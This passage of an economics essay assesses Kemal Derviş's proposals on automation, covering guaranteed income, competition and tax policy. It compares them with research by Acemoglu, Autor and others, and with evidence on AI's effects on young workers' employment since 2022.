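The 2017 range is reasonably accurate. The 2019 claim is nearly right if children receive the full payment and the comparison is with the budget for 2018, the last complete fiscal year when the column appeared. But Conroy and Derviş define the payment as going to "every adult citizen", which would have cost at most three-quarters of the budget.

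They preferred a *guaranteed basic income*, also called a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes and shrinks as earnings rise:

benefit = guarantee − withdrawal rate × earnings

The benefit stops when the formula reaches zero. With a guarantee of $12,000 and a withdrawal rate of 50%, someone earning $10,000 receives $7,000 (12,000 − 0.5 × 10,000) and has $17,000 in total. Payments stop at earnings of $24,000. Conroy and Derviş argue that such a scheme could be more affordable than a universal payment and would give people on low incomes an incentive to work. The table compares total incomes under three schemes, before any other taxes:

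| Earnings | Universal payment of $12,000 | Guaranteed basic income | Benefit withdrawn in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| $10,000 | $22,000 | $17,000 | $12,000 |
| $20,000 | $32,000 | $22,000 | $20,000 |
| $30,000 | $42,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

The claim about incentives is correct for people moving from no work into a small job, if the guaranteed income is compared with a benefit that falls by a dollar for every dollar earned. Taking a $10,000 job adds $5,000 to their income instead of nothing. But the effect reverses at higher earnings. Someone whose earnings rise from $12,000 to $20,000 keeps all of the extra $8,000 under the old system if the benefit has already run out, and only $4,000 under the guaranteed income. Compared with the universal payment, the guaranteed income weakens the reward for work at all earnings below $24,000.

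That last comparison is unfair to Derviş because it omits the tax needed to pay for the universal scheme. But including the tax weakens his argument about cost. Suppose the government pays everyone $12,000 and takes 50% of the first $24,000 they earn. A person earning $10,000 then pays $5,000 in tax and has $17,000, and a person earning $30,000 pays $12,000 and has $30,000. These are the same incomes as under the guaranteed scheme. Government spending looks far larger on paper under the universal scheme because the state pays millions of people money that it then takes back in tax. The difference in cost depends on how generous each scheme is and who pays the taxes, which the comparison with the federal budget leaves out.

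There are still practical reasons to choose one or the other. A universal payment arrives regardless of earnings, which would suit app workers whose income varies from month to month. A guaranteed income has to track those earnings and may pay too late. But it adjusts to how much damage technology does. If a million people fell from $30,000 a year to $10,000, it would pay out an extra $7 billion without a new law, and if they kept their jobs it would cost nothing more. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner argue in a 2026 study of AI and the federal budget that policies that work in very different economic scenarios are especially valuable. The guaranteed income seems to be a reasonable candidate, provided that tax revenue does not collapse along with wages.

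### Competition, taxes and compensation

Benefits would help the people who lost from new technology, but they would not limit the power of the companies that gained. To limit that power, Derviş wanted stronger competition policy, which would also reduce profits. In the earlier ride-hailing example, where each ride costs $10 to provide, effective rivals would push the fare toward $10, and the $34 of profit would return to the three riders. Competition policy could change who received the gains, but it would not bring back the jobs that software had replaced.

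He hoped that two large trade agreements would help restrain global monopolies, provided that powerful interests did not dictate the terms. Neither took the form he expected:

- The Trans-Pacific Partnership lost its largest member in January 2017, when President Trump withdrew the United States. The other eleven countries signed a revised version in March 2018, which took effect for six of them that December and for the last of them in 2023. It requires members to have competition laws, but they cannot use its dispute panels to enforce that chapter against one another.
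- Talks on the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership stalled at the end of 2016, and in 2019 the European Union declared its negotiating mandate obsolete.

The European Union instead used its own legislation to restrain large platforms, through the Digital Markets Act of 2022.

Derviş also wanted high earners and very profitable companies to be taxed adequately to pay for the new benefits, and countries to cooperate against profit shifting. He said such avoidance involved hundreds of billions of dollars. The 2019 column describes tax competition as a "weakest-link" problem, in which a few countries can undo the efforts of the others. If most countries tax profits at 25% and one taxes them at 5%, a company that moves $1 billion of profit there on paper saves $200 million. None of his columns on the accounts gives a tax rate or a total cost for them.

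In *The Win-Win Fantasy of Liberal Democracy*, written after the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's first election, Derviş (2016) rejected the idea that elites only needed to listen and communicate better, because people's interests would still diverge. He argued that the main winners from trade and technology had to compensate the losers through taxes, subsidies and employment support, policies he called "fundamentally not win-win". The very rich might permanently lose substantial wealth, though they would remain rich.

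Derviş was writing about a situation where the gains from new technology already belong to people with the political influence to defend them. Many economists would object that compensation can leave everyone better off, but that is compared with a world without the technology. Suppose a new machine gives its owners 100 and costs workers 60. If the owners pay the workers 70, the owners are still 30 better off than without the machine, and the workers are 10 better off. But owners who already have the 100 would lose 70 to a tax, so they have every reason to oppose it.

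## How his views compare with those of Acemoglu and Autor

Derviş's columns on technology and work cite neither Daron Acemoglu nor David Autor, the MIT economists behind much of the academic research on automation, so he never compared his views with theirs. In their overview for *Productive Equity*, the book by Bell and colleagues, Derviş and Qureshi do cite the two economists for the idea that new tasks replace old ones. They also write that the number of jobs automation will eliminate "may be the wrong question to focus on", because that number leaves out the jobs technology creates. This view differs greatly from that of the January 2016 column, with its forecast about 40% of jobs. Derviş may have changed his mind, or Qureshi may have written the passage.

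### Whether new jobs replace the lost ones

Derviş thought comparable jobs appeared too slowly, but he didn't explain what makes them appear. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built a model that does. They treat production as many tasks, each done by labor or capital, whichever is cheaper. Automation moves tasks from labor to capital, so firms need fewer workers. It also makes production cheaper, so output grows and firms need more people for the tasks that machines cannot do. Over time, firms also create new tasks for people. Tyson and Zysman (2022), in *Automation, AI & Work*, apply the same three effects to AI and warn that the losses can be immediate while the gains take years or decades.

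If every task takes an equal share of spending, the model reduces to one line:

Total pay = s × Y

Here s is the share of tasks that people do and Y is the value of output. Suppose people do 60 of 100 tasks and output is 100, so total pay (s × Y) is 60. If machines then take over six of people's tasks and output rises by 5%, total pay falls to 56.7 (0.54 × 105). Output would have to rise by about 11% to keep total pay at 60. If firms also invent six new tasks for people, which replace six old ones that machines did, s returns to 0.60 and total pay rises to 63.

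Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it replaces people but barely raises productivity. One example is a self-checkout machine that costs almost as much as the cashier it replaces. Such automation would explain how Derviş could be right about both rapid displacement and slow productivity growth. In the task model, that combination is the worst for workers. The faster productivity growth he hoped for in 2018 would be good for jobs, even if machines caused it.

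The model gives some support to his pessimism. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that displacement reduced American labor demand by 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, the displacement effect grew to 0.70% a year and the effect of new tasks fell to 0.35%. Derviş had already made roughly the same claim, but without figures.

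In their best-known test, *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo measured the effect of industrial robots across 722 local labor markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They predicted each area's exposure from its mix of industries and how quickly the same industries in Europe had installed robots. This kept local events, such as a failing factory automating as a last resort, from distorting the result. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. If about 60% of people work, there are about 1,670 people for every thousand workers, so a drop of 0.2 percentage points means about 3.3 fewer jobs per robot.

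The result may not carry over to other countries, let alone to software. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, found that total employment in Germany did not fall, because growth in services made up for the lost manufacturing jobs. German manufacturers mostly kept their existing workers and took on fewer young ones.

Qureshi was less worried about job losses than Derviş. In a 2017 column, *The not-so-dire future of work*, he pointed out that John Maynard Keynes and Wassily Leontief had both predicted mass technological unemployment that never came. He also cited an estimate that new tasks and job titles explained about half of recent American employment growth. Derviş's concern was whether a displaced clerk could get one of the new jobs, which the estimate doesn't measure. Both men still recommended much the same policies, including retraining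 and portable benefits, despite their different forecasts.

Acemoglu doubts that AI will replace many people soon. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that about 20% of tasks were exposed to AI and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He put the average cost saving on each at 14.4%, so total factor productivity would rise by only 0.66% over the decade (4.6% × 14.4%).

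As MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains, the French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different inputs into the same formula. Their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's. Acemoglu's 23% came from research on computer vision, and his figure for cost savings came from early experiments with chatbots. AI has improved so much since then that his estimate is now mainly of historical interest.

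However, he has not moved far from it. In a July 2026 essay, which the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网) translated that October, he expects AI to be able to replace less than 5% of work completely over the next ten years, and says the gains have yet to show in the productivity statistics. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), from an institute at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, covers a much wider range. In its modest scenario, AI adds 0.1 percentage points to unemployment by 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, GDP grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Derviş's worries about speed would apply to the extreme scenario but hardly at all to the modest one.

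### Which workers lose

Autor starts from the fact that most jobs combine several tasks, so a machine that takes over one can make the others more valuable. Suppose a bookkeeper spends half her day entering invoices and the other half advising four clients. If software enters the invoices, she can advise eight. Her day is then worth more if clients want the extra advice and few other people can give it.

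Many workers in the middle of the pay scale fared worse because older computers could only follow explicit rules, which suited them to clerical work and repetitive production. They could not replace managers at the top or cleaners and carers at the bottom. Autor and other economists call the resulting decline in middle-wage work polarization. Derviş and Qureshi accept this account in their overview and report that the share of middle-skill jobs in rich countries fell by about 9.5 percentage points between 1995 and 2015, while the share of high-skill jobs rose by about 7.5 points and that of low-skill jobs by about 2.

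This is the strongest evidence for Derviş's claim about mid-level jobs, but it describes an older technology. An economist interviewed in Social Europe's *The Limits Of The Digital Revolution* argues that computers already do most repetitive information work. The remaining clerical workers solve problems and coordinate events, and automation is moving up toward abstract reasoning and down toward physical work.

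Autor also studied where new jobs come from, which Derviş did not. In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor, Chin and colleagues used the Census Bureau's historical lists of job titles to show that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since 1980 it has been mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services, so fewer of the new jobs were comparable to the ones that machines were taking. A finding like this would have made Derviş's 2016 argument much stronger.

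With Neil Thompson, Autor then asked what happens to people who stay in a job after a machine takes over part of it. Their answer in *Expertise* (2025) depends on which part goes:

- If the machine takes the easy tasks, the remaining work demands more skill. Pay rises, but fewer people qualify and employment falls. This happened to accounting clerks.
- If the machine takes the difficult tasks, more people can do what is left. Employment rises and pay falls, as it did for inventory clerks.

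Uber fits the second case well. Once a phone could find the route, drivers no longer needed to know the city, so more people could drive for a living and existing drivers lost their advantage. Derviş had noticed that there were more jobs but worse ones, and he attributed both changes to the platform's power, whereas Autor and Thompson's explanation does not depend on that power and would hold even if ten small companies ran the apps.

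Autor thinks AI could help the middle of the labor market. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), he argues that it could let people with less formal training take on work now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other professionals, as nurse practitioners already do in medicine. That would shrink the skill premium, which Derviş expected to keep rising. But *Expertise* implies that letting more people do expert work also makes existing experts less scarce. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson seem to recognize this in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026). They separate "expertise-leveling" technologies from those that create new tasks, and consider only the second kind unambiguously good for workers.

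### The employment evidence since 2022

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed group of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, their employment grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The economists therefore see no sign of widespread job losses.

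Young workers are the exception. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was thus 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the same occupations rose by about 10%. Employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were largest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

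AI may not be the cause. Many critics blamed the rise in interest rates, and the same economists replied to them in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* in February 2026. The table shows how much less employment grew for 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for each rival explanation. It covers a smaller set of firms with records going back to 2018.

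| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Exposure to interest rates | 17.8 points | 4.1 |
| Working from home | 15.2 points | 4.6 |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 points | 5.3 |
| All three | 8.0 points | 5.7 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, but education explains about half of it. With all three adjustments, the data are consistent with no gap. Exposed jobs employ many graduates, so a weak market for graduates could produce the same pattern without AI. But AI might be good at what colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education would remove part of AI's effect. A similar gap exists among jobs that do not require a degree, which makes a general glut of graduates a less convincing explanation.

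The headline number is also now measured differently. The 16% decline reported by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) was adjusted for changes in hiring at each firm, but the 19% is not. Without that adjustment, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* acknowledges that the firm-adjusted estimates have become more sensitive to the choice of method, and that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic.

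Other researchers found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. That start date casts some doubt on AI as the cause, since few companies could have reorganized their work around ChatGPT within weeks of its release. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. But total employment at firms that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

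Unemployment figures show much less. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the official American household survey for June to August 2026. They found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates, whether they compared them with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed made the rate nearly two points higher, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either. These findings do not necessarily contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who cannot find a programming job and works in a shop still counts as employed. Derviş would have asked whether the two jobs were comparable.

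The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6% said they had taken a job that did not exist before AI, such as labeling data. The survey does not establish whether the new jobs were as good as the lost ones. It also misses jobs that employers decided not to advertise, since workers cannot report losing them.

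So far, the evidence fits Derviş's picture only in part. Among the occupations exposed to AI, employment of young people has fallen both in customer service, which is close to what he meant by mid-level work, and in software development, which is well-paid professional work. In both, age seems to matter more than the level of the job. He expected older workers with outdated skills to suffer most, but they have kept their jobs while employers have hired fewer beginners. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that AI replaces book knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through practice.

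*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. It found no effect on employment, but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023. The decline was 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter, with no significant effect among top earners. The payroll study found little change in base pay, so the two studies differ on how employers are adjusting. Neither indicates that workers in the middle of the pay scale were harmed most.

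### What governments should do

Derviş mostly took the technology as given and asked how to protect people from its effects, through citizen accounts, a guaranteed income and stronger competition policy. Acemoglu and Autor also want governments to influence what companies build. In their paper with Simon Johnson, they imagine three AI tools for aircraft maintenance, including two that might both keep the planes flying but would affect mechanics differently. One guides untrained people through repairs, so the airline no longer needs trained mechanics. The other analyzes the mechanic's data and photographs, recommends tests and fills in the paperwork, but relies on the mechanic's judgment, so it makes a mechanic's training more valuable.

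They think companies will build too many tools of the first kind, partly because these look more profitable and partly because many AI researchers regard replacing people as the goal of the field. Their nine proposals include public investment in AI for health care and education, antitrust enforcement, protection for workers whose expertise companies copy, and looser licensing rules. They also want to change the tax code. If a worker costs $100 before tax and a machine that does the same job costs $110, a 25% tax on labor and a 5% tax on machines raise those costs to $125 and $115.50. The company then buys the machine, although it uses more resources. Equal tax rates would remove this incentive without penalizing machines that are cheaper before tax.

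In their overview, Derviş and Qureshi cite Acemoglu and Restrepo on taxes that may encourage "excessive automation", and recommend taxing different kinds of capital income more evenly. In the foreword, Derviş and Bell favor a technology policy that aims from the start to reduce poverty and inequality, rather than correcting the results later. But these passages are from a book with several authors, and Derviş did not develop them in his columns. Qureshi opposed a tax on robots as counterproductive. That position is compatible with equal tax rates but not with slowing automation for its own sake.

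Steering has its own critics. The economist Joshua Gans complains that he cannot tell from the paper what pro-worker AI is. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) argues that technology's effects on jobs depend on millions of business decisions that no government can plan. For example, if the mechanic's assistant lets each mechanic service twice as many planes and the airline has no more planes to service, half the mechanics may lose their jobs. An official who approves the subsidy would have to predict demand for maintenance as well as understand the tool.

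Derviş's insurance approach has the advantage of requiring no such prediction, but it works best for someone who has a job and loses it. A 23-year-old whom nobody hires has little or nothing in a French-style training account, because people build up the balance by working. The version of his scheme that granted claims based on legal residence would give her something to spend, but not the experience that employers reward in older workers. The tool that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson imagine might help more with this, since it would also generate realistic faults for trainee mechanics to practice on, as a flight simulator does for pilots.
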